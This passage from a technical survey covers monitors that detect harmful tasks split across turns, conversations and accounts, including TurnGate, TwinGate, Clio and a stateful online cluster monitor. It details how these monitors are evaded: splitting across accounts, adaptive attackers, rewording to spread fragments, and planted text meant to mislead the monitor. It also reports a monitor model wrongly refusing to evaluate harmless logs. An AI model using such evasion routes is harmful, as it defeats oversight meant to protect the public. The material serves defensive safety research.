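| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Intention Analysis with GPT-OSS-120B | 2.3% | 4.5% | 63.8% | 31.7% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard received the whole dialogue and the draft answer but still missed almost every harmful dialogue. A complete record is therefore not enough if the classifier was built to recognise openly harmful text. By contrast, Intention Analysis with GPT-OSS-120B missed few harmful dialogues but blocked nearly 98% of the harmless ones, which amounts to refusing the topic.

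TurnGate has the best balance, although it had the advantage of training on dialogues made in the same way as the test dialogues. It still interrupted one harmless dialogue in six. Shen and colleagues chose these dialogues to be difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower, but chemists and security engineers have conversations like these routinely. TurnGate also blocked 41% of harmful dialogues before they contained enough to complete the harmful task. A provider may not mind these early blocks, but they show that the monitor often responds to the direction of a conversation without having found the answer that completes the task.

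TurnGate missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity dialogues when trained only on chemistry, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity. It also became less effective as attackers kept trying. Against an automated attacker that changed its approach after each block, the attack success rate rose from 26% after one round of five attempts to a little under 68% after five rounds.

The definition of $t^*$ creates another problem. TurnGate treats every answer before the last necessary one as acceptable, so the user keeps them all. If another model will supply the missing answer, the block comes too late, even though TurnGate worked as intended.

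Even a perfect TurnGate fails if the student asks each of the four bridge questions in a new conversation. No single conversation then contains enough for the essay, so $t^* = \infty$ in all four, and by TurnGate's own standard it should allow everything. A provider could join an account's conversations before applying the monitor, but this helps only if the student uses one account. If several people share an account, the monitor would treat answers given to different people as if one person had them all, and might refuse to answer a harmless user because the answer seemed to complete the set.

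TurnGate needs no stored history if it checks the transcript the client resends, though the provider's own copy of the answers is more reliable. The service must hold back each answer until TurnGate has checked it, so the user waits longer.

### Separating the record from the verdict

A complete history is useful only if the model reading it can keep track of it. Pramod and colleagues mention two results that suggest models struggle to do this. Arike and colleagues (2026) found that monitors often do better when they see less. Hills and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Showing monitors more history didn't help on its own, and only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the agent.

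*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of length, but with AI agents rather than people who send requests to a model. The agent reads a user's email to find out what she owes her friends, and then pays them. In the harmful versions, it also breaks a rule in one of four ways, such as paying the wrong person or splitting a large prohibited transfer into several small ones. Each harmful record has a matching record without the violation. The researchers added irrelevant email and file searches until the longest records exceeded 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

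A monitor gave each record a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues then calculated the suspicion gap,

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\mu$ is an average score. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the monitor can't tell the two kinds of record apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated them reasonably well in short records, but above 50,000 tokens its gap almost disappeared. In records of more than 30,000 tokens, some monitors even gave the harmless versions higher scores.

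In the proposed remedy, one model reads the full record and writes a short ledger of relevant facts in neutral language, without judging them. Another model then reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. With Sonnet 4.5, this raised the gap above 1.5 for most of the four violations, even in the longest records.

The neutral language also prevented refusals. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for split transfers, it refused to evaluate every record of up to 40,000 tokens and more than 80% of the longest ones, apparently because it misclassified the question as a request for help with money laundering. It did not refuse when the task was described as extracting facts from a log. But the neutral ledger sometimes left out what made split transfers suspicious, and the second model gave them lower scores. Split transfers, the violation most like decomposition, were therefore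 among the harder ones to capture in the ledger.

The comparison also somewhat favours the ledger, because Yang and colleagues wrote separate extraction instructions for each of the four violations but gave the ordinary monitor one general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Part of the improvement probably comes from telling the model what to look for, which a provider watching for unknown campaigns can't do as precisely. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model in the test, also gained little on the harder violations.

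A ledger makes a long history easier to judge, but it can't correct a history that contains the wrong requests. In their work on unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues adapted both the ledger and the sequential monitor to users' requests, and neither stopped the split tasks while staying within the study's limits on false blocks. A campaign spread over four accounts leaves one harmless-looking fact in each ledger. When several people share an account, the ledger can lead to a wrong conclusion even if every entry is accurate. For example, three relatives who each send a small payment from a joint account would look like one person splitting a large payment.

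## Searching the history of the whole stream

A provider can stop depending on account data by keeping one history of all requests. The essay writer's four questions are then in the same history whichever accounts they came from, but the monitor has to find them among everyone else's requests.

### What a global history requires

The simplest global history would be a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the most recent requests from the whole stream together. At 1,000 requests a second, the last 100 requests cover a tenth of a second. If the essay writer spends five minutes on each answer, about 300,000 other requests arrive before the next question. At 50 words per request, a window that long would contain about 15 million words, and the classifier would have to reread it for every new request.

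To make a global history work, the service has to do the following:

1. Store some trace of every request, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.
2. Retrieve the few stored requests that bear on the new one.
3. Recognise a shared purpose behind texts that may have no subject or wording in common.
4. Decide before it releases the answer.
5. Forget old requests, because memory is finite and contracts and laws limit what a provider may keep.

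Security researchers met a simpler version of this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker who wants a picture mislabelled typically sends many slightly altered copies and learns from each result. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting this from the history of queries. The design kept a separate store for each account, so anyone who opened more accounts could defeat it, as Feng, Fawaz and colleagues explain in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). *Blacklight* (2020) instead used one global store of short fingerprints and rejected any image too similar to an earlier one. No attack succeeded in its developers' tests, but every rejection reveals something about which images the defence treats as similar. Feng and colleagues built attacks that used this information,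 and success rates rose to almost 100% against all four defences they tested, including Blacklight. Researchers are still working on stronger versions, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a check for patterns over time in the classifier's results.

The search is harder for language requests than for images. The image defences only had to find near-copies, but the fragments of one task may look unrelated, and a search for similar texts would then miss them.

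### Two encoders

Sun and colleagues designed the monitor TwinGate to work without identity data, and it searches a global history of this kind. Most providers know more about their traffic than this, but designing without that information shows how much a monitor can do with text alone.

TwinGate turns each request $q_t$ into two embeddings. The first, $s_t$, comes from a frozen encoder, a pretrained model whose parameters stay fixed. This embedding captures the request's literal meaning, so two wordings of the same question lie close together. The second, $z_t$, comes from an intent encoder. Sun and colleagues trained this encoder, starting from the general-purpose encoder DeBERTaV3, to place requests close together if they serve the same prohibited task, even when their subjects differ.

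Both encoders scale their embeddings to length 1. The similarity of two embeddings is then their dot product, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

### Training the intent encoder

The training data labels each harmful request with the task it came from. Training proceeds in batches that contain fragments of at least two prohibited tasks along with harmless requests. For each harmful request $i$ in a batch $B$, let $P(i)$ be the other requests in the batch that belong to the same task, and let $n_i$ be how many there are. Each of these related requests, $p$, gives a fraction

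$$r_{ip} = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p / T}}{\sum_{j \in B,\, j \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j / T}}.$$

The product $z_i \cdot z_p$ is the similarity between $i$ and $p$. The sum in the denominator runs over every request $j$ in the batch except $i$ itself, whether harmful or harmless. $T$, the temperature, is a fixed number that controls how sharply the fraction reacts to differences in similarity. The loss, a number that training tries to reduce, is the average of $-\log r_{ip}$ over the related requests:

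$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \left(-\log r_{ip}\right).$$

The fraction is large when $i$ is much closer to $p$ than to everything else. Suppose a batch has one related request and two harmless ones, and $T = 0.1$. If the similarity is 0.5 to the related request and 0.4 and 0.1 to the harmless ones, the fraction is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If training moves these similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the fraction rises above 0.999 and the loss falls almost to zero.

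The loss for the whole batch averages over the harmful requests only:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{mal}}|} \sum_{i \in B_{\text{mal}}} \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $B_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of harmful requests in the batch. This is why Sun and colleagues call the method asymmetric contrastive learning. A harmless request appears only in the denominator, where it pushes harmful requests away, and nothing pulls it towards other harmless requests. If training gathered harmless requests into tight groups too, two strangers asking ordinary questions about spreadsheets could look like parts of one campaign.

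Two fragments may have too little in common for the encoder to easily learn to connect them directly. Sun and colleagues therefore include the undivided task in the training data under the same label as its fragments. The question about 1930s engineers and the question about flutter don't resemble each other much, but each has something in common with "write my essay on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge". If training brings both within a distance $d$ of that request, they can be at most $2d$ from each other. The researchers removed the undivided task from the test stream, since a person who splits a task never sends it whole.

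### From similarity to a verdict

For each new request, TwinGate finds the highest similarity to any stored request, once for each kind of embedding:

$$m_{\text{sem}} = \max_{q_j \in H_{t-1}} (s_t \cdot s_j), \qquad m_{\text{int}} = \max_{q_j \in H_{t-1}} (z_t \cdot z_j).$$

It compares these with two thresholds, $\tau_{\text{sem}}$ for literal meaning and $\tau_{\text{int}}$ for intent.

1. If $m_{\text{sem}} > \tau_{\text{sem}}$, the request counts as a repeat. It inherits the verdict on the earlier request, and the intent embedding plays no part.
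2. Otherwise, if $m_{\text{int}} > \tau_{\text{int}}$, the service blocks the request.
3. Otherwise the service allows it.

The service then stores both embeddings and the verdict. The encoders are small enough to finish while the main model is still processing the request, so the service can reach a verdict before the model answers.

Two copies of the same question have identical intent embeddings. Without the inherited verdict from the first step, the system would block the second person to ask any common question because their question resembles the first person's.

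The second step doesn't check whether the earlier request was harmful, and TwinGate usually can't determine this. The step treats closeness in the intent embedding as evidence in itself, which is sound only if training has separated harmless requests from fragments and from one another.

To follow one request through the system, suppose the tutoring service has trained TwinGate to recognise essay writing and has set $\tau_{\text{sem}} = 0.95$ and $\tau_{\text{int}} = 0.80$. The similarities in this table are invented.

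| Request, in order of arrival | $m_{\text{sem}}$ | $m_{\text{int}}$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writer asks what engineers of the 1930s assumed | 0.58 | 0.31 | Allow |
| Essay writer asks how the bridge's deck moved | 0.71 | 0.76 | Allow |
| A cook asks for a soup recipe | 0.90 | 0.22 | Allow |
| Essay writer asks about flutter | 0.69 | 0.88 | Block |
| Physics student asks about flutter in the same words | 1.00 | Not used | Block, inherited |

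The essay writer's question about flutter isn't close enough in literal meaning to any stored request to count as a repeat. But its intent embedding has a similarity of 0.88 to that of the question about the deck, so the service blocks it, although the essay writer already has two answers by then.

The block carries over to the physics student, who has done nothing wrong. Rewording the question might not help, because the new wording could still be close to the question about the deck. The outcome for both people also depends on who asks first. If the physics student had asked before the essay writer started, the service would have allowed the question and then applied that approval to the essay writer's identical one.

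The first fragment of a new campaign passes this check because the store contains nothing related to it, unless somebody else has already tried the same task and their fragments are still there.

### Why one neighbour is enough

TwinGate blocks a request when a single stored request exceeds the intent threshold. A more cautious rule would require $k$ such requests. Sun and colleagues compared three values of $k$ on a set of campaigns that split each task in only one way, keeping the false positive rate below 0.2% throughout.

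| Neighbours required ($k$) | Campaign recall | Average position of the first blocked fragment | Answers released before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 | 3.11 |

Each additional neighbour required gives the person at least one more answer before a block is possible. A campaign of three fragments can't be caught with $k = 3$, because its last fragment has only two predecessors. This probably explains some of the drop to 51%. Requiring one neighbour also uses fewer resources, since the service needs only the closest match and doesn't have to keep a count for each suspected campaign.

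The drawback is that a single coincidental match can block a harmless request. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) raises this objection to image defences that compare a new query with individual earlier ones, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. Sun and colleagues limit these mistakes by choosing strict thresholds. They tried many pairs on separate validation data, kept the pair with the highest campaign recall within their limit on false positives, and used it unchanged in the final test.

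### Detection results

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests to train and test TwinGate. It includes 603,842 unrelated harmless requests, 250,625 harmless tasks with their fragments, and 8,681 prohibited tasks with theirs. The prohibited tasks came from four public safety benchmarks and were split into fragments by three language models that no longer refuse requests. An automated check kept a split only if the target model accepted every fragment and the combined answer was harmful and usable. The same three models split the harmless tasks, so that TwinGate couldn't succeed merely by recognising a splitting model's style.

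The researchers used 80% of the tasks for training, 10% for setting the thresholds and 10% for testing, and kept all fragments of a task in the same split. On the test stream, campaign recall exceeded 76% at a false positive rate below 0.2%.

A window monitor, adapted from the sequential monitor for single conversations, had competitive recall but blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. At the same recall, its false positive rate was nearly 100 times TwinGate's. This is expected, because most requests in the window are unrelated to the new one. Llama Guard and another single-request classifier caught far fewer campaigns than TwinGate at the same false positive rate.

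A false positive rate of 0.2% is low for a research result but would still block many harmless requests in a large service. At 1,000 requests a second, it would block two every second, or about 173,000 a day. If the errors were independent, a person who sent 100 harmless requests would have an 18% chance of being blocked at least once.

The true rate could also be higher, because the harmless requests in the test were relatively easy. Sun and colleagues took them from public collections of ordinary instructions and discarded any that Llama Guard flagged. This removed some harmless questions on dangerous-sounding subjects, which are among the most likely to land near a fragment. The test also didn't include matched controls like the physics student. When Sun and colleagues later retested an adapted TwinGate with matched controls, it stopped none of the split tasks while staying within their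 limits on false blocks.

### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of TwinGate one at a time and compared how recall and the false positive rate changed together.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No frozen encoder, so no inherited verdicts | Significant decline |
| An ordinary pretrained encoder in place of the intent encoder | Much worse |
| Training that pulls harmless requests together too | Severe collapse |
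| No undivided tasks in the training data | Substantially worse |
| One splitting model's fragments left out of training and used as the test | Slightly worse |

The replacement for the intent encoder had nearly a billion parameters, more than the original, so a more powerful general encoder doesn't solve the problem by itself. The intent encoder connects the fragments because it was trained on prohibited tasks, which makes it dependent on its training data. The test tasks were new to TwinGate, but they came from the same four benchmarks as the training tasks. A campaign of a kind that none of those benchmarks covers might look like ordinary traffic.

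The decline without a frozen encoder would probably be larger in a real service. Sun and colleagues removed duplicate requests from the dataset, but many real users ask the same thing, and without inherited verdicts TwinGate would block most of those repeated requests.

The good result with an unfamiliar splitting model is more reassuring, because it suggests that the encoder learned something about the tasks and didn't just memorise how one model phrases fragments. But the unfamiliar model was closely related to one that remained in the training data, so the test doesn't show how TwinGate would handle fragments that a person wrote.

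### Tests against attackers who adapt

Sun and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that chose each new request based on earlier answers. It completed about 99% of its tasks without a defence and about 9% against TwinGate. Versions built to avoid detection succeeded in at most 18% of cases, even with complete knowledge of TwinGate's parameters. Allowing more attempts made no meaningful difference. When the researchers tried to make TwinGate block other people's harmless requests, the false positive rate stayed near 0.2%.

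The 9% is lower than a campaign recall of 76% would suggest. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's failed attempts, which were also stored and gave later fragments more neighbours to match. A person who planned the questions in advance and sent only four would leave far fewer fragments in the store. The developers of the image defences also reported strong results against adaptive attackers, before Feng and colleagues designed better attacks, so tests by TwinGate's own developers can't settle whether it resists adaptive attackers.

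There is also a theoretical limit on how many fragments can pass. To stay below the intent threshold, their embeddings must be separated from one another by an angle of at least $r = \arccos(\tau_{\text{int}})$. To serve the same task, they must also stay within some angle $R$ of it. For small angles, the number of fragments that fit is at most

$$n_{\max} \le \left(\frac{2R}{r}\right)^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings can vary. Training lowers this limit by pulling the fragments of a task together, which reduces $R$. But the limit can still be very generous: if $R = r$ and $d = 10$, it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 fragments, while the essay needs only four.

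### How far back the store reaches

TwinGate keeps its embeddings in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), where it can quickly compare a new request with all of them. Sun and colleagues found that one GPU with 40 GB of memory could hold 6 million embeddings. With 7 million, memory ran out and the slowest checks took much longer.

At 1,000 requests a second, 6 million embeddings cover 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. If an essay writer asked one question before lunch and the next after dinner, the first would no longer be in the store. Holding a full day of traffic would take 30 such GPUs, 15 for each of the two kinds of embedding. Larger vector databases can extend the store, but no service can keep adding to it forever.

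When the store is full, TwinGate merges very similar embeddings into one representative, so a thousand people's requests for the same soup recipe take up one place. Each representative carries the time of its latest match, and the service deletes first those that have gone longest without a match. A fragment therefore stays in the store longer if related requests keep arriving.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a stream in which they placed the fragments of each campaign as far apart as possible. They measured each store's performance by the area under its curve of recall against false positives. A store with room for 25% of the stream's requests performed nearly as well as an unlimited one. Performance declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%.

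The 25% is a share of a finite test stream. In a service that runs continuously, the total number of requests keeps growing, so any fixed store eventually holds less than 25% of it. One GPU's 6 million embeddings would be a quarter of the traffic after 24 million requests, which takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at 1,000 requests a second. A real service might do better, since its traffic contains many duplicates to merge and the test data contained none. But a month-long campaign is still far beyond what the experiment covered.

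### Permission to keep requests

Some customers don't allow the provider to keep their requests at all. Approved OpenAI customers can choose Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. These customers then become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. That is 432 times as long as the 100 minutes that fit on one GPU, so for ordinary traffic a provider would run out of GPU memory long before it reached the retention limit.

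OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the safety systems compatible with zero data retention judge each interaction individually. In principle, a provider could compare a zero-retention customer's request with other customers' stored requests before discarding it. But if two fragments of the same task both came from zero-retention customers, the provider would already have discarded the first when the second arrived.

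Keeping embeddings instead of text may not avoid the problem. An embedding is computed from the customer's content and preserves much of its meaning. In experiments with PromptAnonBench, embeddings alone were enough to match some anonymous conversations to their authors.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and it gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Erasure is difficult in a global history without identities, because the provider can't look up one person's entries and a merged embedding may represent several people's requests. OpenAI customers who want their data stored in Europe must use Zero Data Retention or one of three alternatives to the standard logs.

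One of those alternatives, Safety Retention, shows how hard it is to detect decomposition while keeping little data. OpenAI may impose it on particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, but retention of other content doesn't change. The classifiers wouldn't flag a fragment that looks harmless, so OpenAI would have no record of it to compare with later requests.

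Anthropic made the opposite choice for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period, including for customers who reach the models through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the policy is needed because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

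Both companies have since turned to storage that the customer controls. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated systems examine related interactions and send OpenAI only a limited signal, such as the category and severity of a risk. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes similar automated systems, which analyse a rolling window of traffic and warn the customer's own staff. Until these are ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use some of the covered models in their internal business applications without data retention.

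These arrangements allow stateful moderation for customers who would otherwise refuse it, and they suit a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen an employee's login. But each customer's storage holds only that customer's requests, so the arrangements don't provide a global history. Neither company's announcement describes comparing stored requests across customers.

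## Clustering requests and escalating a few to a language model

TwinGate compares each new request with individual stored requests and blocks it if one of them is close enough. A provider can also use history across accounts by clustering similar requests and having a language model read the few clusters that look suspicious. A language model can weigh more evidence than a similarity threshold can, but it is too slow and expensive to read everything, so a cheaper method has to select what the model reads.

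### Clustering after the fact

The easiest time to do this is after the service has answered. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system of that name, which Anthropic built to study how people use its models without having staff read raw conversations. It works on a batch of stored conversations:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done.
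2. An encoder turns each summary into an embedding.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

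Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

When Anthropic studies ordinary usage, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. This filter would discard a campaign of four requests. Anthropic turns it off for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace a cluster to its accounts.

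In one investigation, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Clio also found several accounts that were reselling access.

Anthropic still uses the system. It is now called Anthropic Insights, and outside researchers can use it to ask questions about conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company looks for abuse by combining clustering with hierarchical summarisation. Hierarchical summarisation condenses individual interactions into summaries, then checks an account's summaries for behaviour that is suspicious only in aggregate. Unlike clustering by topic, it therefore depends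 on the account corresponding to one user.

### What a later review can prevent

Reviewing a request after the model has answered can't undo the answer, but it can lead to bans and better classifiers, so its value depends on how much of the campaign is still to come. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Banning the accounts could protect future users, but these people had already talked to the personas.

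Bans also work poorly if the operator has spare accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used in a distillation campaign that it attributes to Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges in this campaign between May and July 2026. Its investigators now try to trace such accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually. Because the investigators combine several methods, these cases are better evidence about the timing of later reviews than about how well clustering works.

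A later review can also improve the checks that run before the model answers. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and that they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

The main weakness of clustering is that it can miss short campaigns. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The essay writer's four questions could easily end up in separate clusters about physics, bridges and the history of engineering, each with thousands of harmless questions. Clio also leaves out trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Because its clusters can be wrong, Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts based on a cluster alone.

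### Harmless users also form clusters

Students with the same homework send similar questions, and a company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured how much such similarity limits a provider that can tell accounts apart but can't link them.

The study used real WildChat conversations and treated each hashed IP address as an account. Khilar added 50 accounts that worked together to collect answers for training another model, each sending no more requests than a typical user. Every week, the monitor compared each account's topics with the previous month's traffic and looked for a group whose topics had shifted in the same direction. It raised an alarm if the group stood out more than the most coordinated groups of earlier weeks.

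Khilar tested the monitor on 17 weeks of data kept aside until the design was final. It caught campaigns built from standard training datasets in 86 to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In earlier tests, monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none. But harmless users who ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts also set off an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the real campaigns did.

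The 50 accounts also made up 14 to 50% of the accounts being compared, whereas they would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 active accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught most campaigns while keeping false alarms low. But the monitor could find 96 to 100% of the colluding accounts when the provider already knew 30% of them from other evidence, although this test assumed a known campaign size and ideal thresholds.

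### Clustering requests as they arrive

To stop a campaign partway through, a monitor has to group requests before the service answers them. Davis Brown, who also led the work on suspicion buffers, built such a monitor with colleagues and described it in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. The monitor is meant for AI agents, so each request $x_t$ includes the agent's context so far, which may contain earlier messages and tool outputs.

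1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only $x_t$, gives it a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns $x_t$ into an embedding $e_t$.
3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each of the $M_t$ existing clusters and finds the nearest, $j^* = \arg\max_j \, (e_t \cdot c_j)$.
4. If even the nearest centre is less similar than a threshold $\tau_{\text{route}}$, the system opens a new cluster centred on $e_t$. Otherwise it moves the nearest centre slightly to take account of $e_t$.
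5. It adds $x_t$ and $s_t$ to the cluster's buffer and removes duplicates.
6. It checks two triggers, and if neither fires, the service allows the request.
7. If either fires, a language model called the cross-context monitor reads $x_t$ alongside the most suspicious earlier entries in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request.

A running average is a simple way to update a centre. If a cluster already contains $n$ embeddings, the new centre is

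$$c_{j^*} + \frac{e_t - c_{j^*}}{n + 1},$$

which requires only the old centre and the count. The system also merges clusters that repeatedly receive the same contexts.

The first trigger fires when the new request is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. The second fires when related contexts keep arriving from different accounts and the cluster has accumulated enough evidence. Let $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \ldots$ be the scores in its buffer, from highest to lowest. The evidence is sufficient if

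$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad s_{(k)} > \sigma,$$

where the researchers tune the thresholds $\theta$ and $\sigma$ on separate data. Suppose $k = 3$, $\theta = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. Scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 lead to a review even though none is high. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 have the same total but don't, because the third is too low.

Several weak signals can therefore add up, but only if the individual requests produce some signal. The four questions about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would probably all score close to zero, so neither trigger would fire even if the questions were in the same cluster.

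The fragments also have to be similar enough to share a cluster. Brown's team argues that the attack's objective gives them subtle features in common, and uses a general-purpose encoder to find these features. TwinGate performed much worse with that kind of encoder, perhaps because its test tasks covered many subjects, while parts of one cyberattack often concern the same files or system.

The cross-context monitor has written instructions to check first whether the evidence comes from one session or several. It should treat repeated harmful steps across sessions as strong evidence of organised misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. It should allow requests if the evidence is isolated, defensive or educational, and it should never follow instructions inside the texts it reviews.

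### The cost of one request

The researchers express the cost of checking request $t$ as

$$T_t = O(1) + O(dM_t + M_t \log M_t) + q_t C_{\text{cc}}.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ describes how the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors. The first term is the computation for the standard monitor, which doesn't depend on how much history the service keeps. In the second term, $dM_t$ covers comparing an embedding of $d$ numbers with $M_t$ centres, and $M_t \log M_t$ covers sorting the results. In the last term, $C_{\text{cc}}$ is the computation for the cross-context monitor, and $q_t$ is 1 if the system escalates the request and 0 otherwise.

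The alternatives depend on $N_t$, the number of stored contexts. The last column below assumes embeddings of 1,000 numbers, a million stored contexts and 10,000 clusters.

| Method | Growth in cost per new request | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with cluster centres | $dM_t$ | 10 million |
| Compare with every stored context | $dN_t$ | 1 billion |
| Cluster everything again | $dN_t^2$ | 1,000 trillion |

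Clustering everything again is clearly impossible for live requests, but comparing each request with every stored context is more practical than the table suggests. TwinGate does this with 6 million embeddings on one graphics processor, so using cluster centres matters most when the history is much larger than that. More varied traffic also produces more clusters, and in the experiments the memory required grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

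The $O(1)$ term represents a language model reading every request, so it could be the largest part of the bill for a provider that doesn't already do this.

### Results on simulated traffic

In the test attack, a weaker model split cybersecurity exercises among separate instances of a stronger one and combined their results, without giving any instance the full objective. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten difficult exercises alone and about 37% with GPT-5.2's help. A standard monitor that checked one context at a time caught these distributed attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

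To simulate a service's traffic, the researchers inserted conversations from 50 distributed attacks at random among public records of coding agents and web chats. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. GPT-4.1 mini did all the judging in both the online monitor and the standard monitor used for comparison. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

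| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Online, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor did better here than the earlier figure of one fifth might suggest. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, and a monitor has many chances during a long campaign to make the one refusal it needs.

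The online monitor was consistently better than the standard one, but neither was precise enough to block people automatically in a large service. With $r$ harmless conversations for each harmful one and a false positive rate of $f$, precision (here the harmful share of refused conversations) can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + rf},$$

even if the monitor refuses every harmful conversation. For the online monitor, this limit is 76 to 81% at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 100, it is 40% with the stricter threshold and 19% with the looser one.

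The researchers also counted how many harmful steps each attack completed before the first refusal. At a ratio of 100, the online monitor reduced this from 37.2 to 25.4 steps, about 30%. They counted a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the reduction comes from catching more campaigns (85.0% instead of 68.3%). Completing 25 steps is still a lot, since a campaign that needs only four answers would finish well before that.

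Brown's team reports that the advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. The recall figures in the table don't show this clearly, because the two ratios use different false positive rates, but they do show that detection becomes harder. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the online monitor had to disrupt roughly 3% of harmless conversations at a ratio of 10 and 4.3% at a ratio of 100. More background traffic probably puts more harmless but suspicious-looking contexts into each cluster, making the real fragments harder for the cross-context monitor to pick out.

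For about 99% of requests, the online monitor took little longer than the standard one, since they needed only a score and a comparison with the cluster centres. The slowest 1%, or ten requests a second in a service that handles 1,000, were mostly requests that also had to wait for the cross-context monitor. Security engineers and others whose ordinary work resembles an attack would probably be delayed more often, because they would trigger more reviews. The comparison is with a service that already uses a language model to judge every request. A provider that doesn't would add the time that takes to all of its traffic.

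### Two months of attacks by people

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

The researchers found that superficial changes in wording could spread one attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, so the final version assigns each request to a set of related clusters. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in the buffers too long and caused false positives, so they removed duplicates and showed the cross-context monitor only the most suspicious entries.

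The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't expected. People developing a jailbreak try many versions of it, and these end up in the same cluster even when they come from different user IDs. The monitor's flagging rate rose as related activity accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers planted text to mislead the cross-context monitor, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation.

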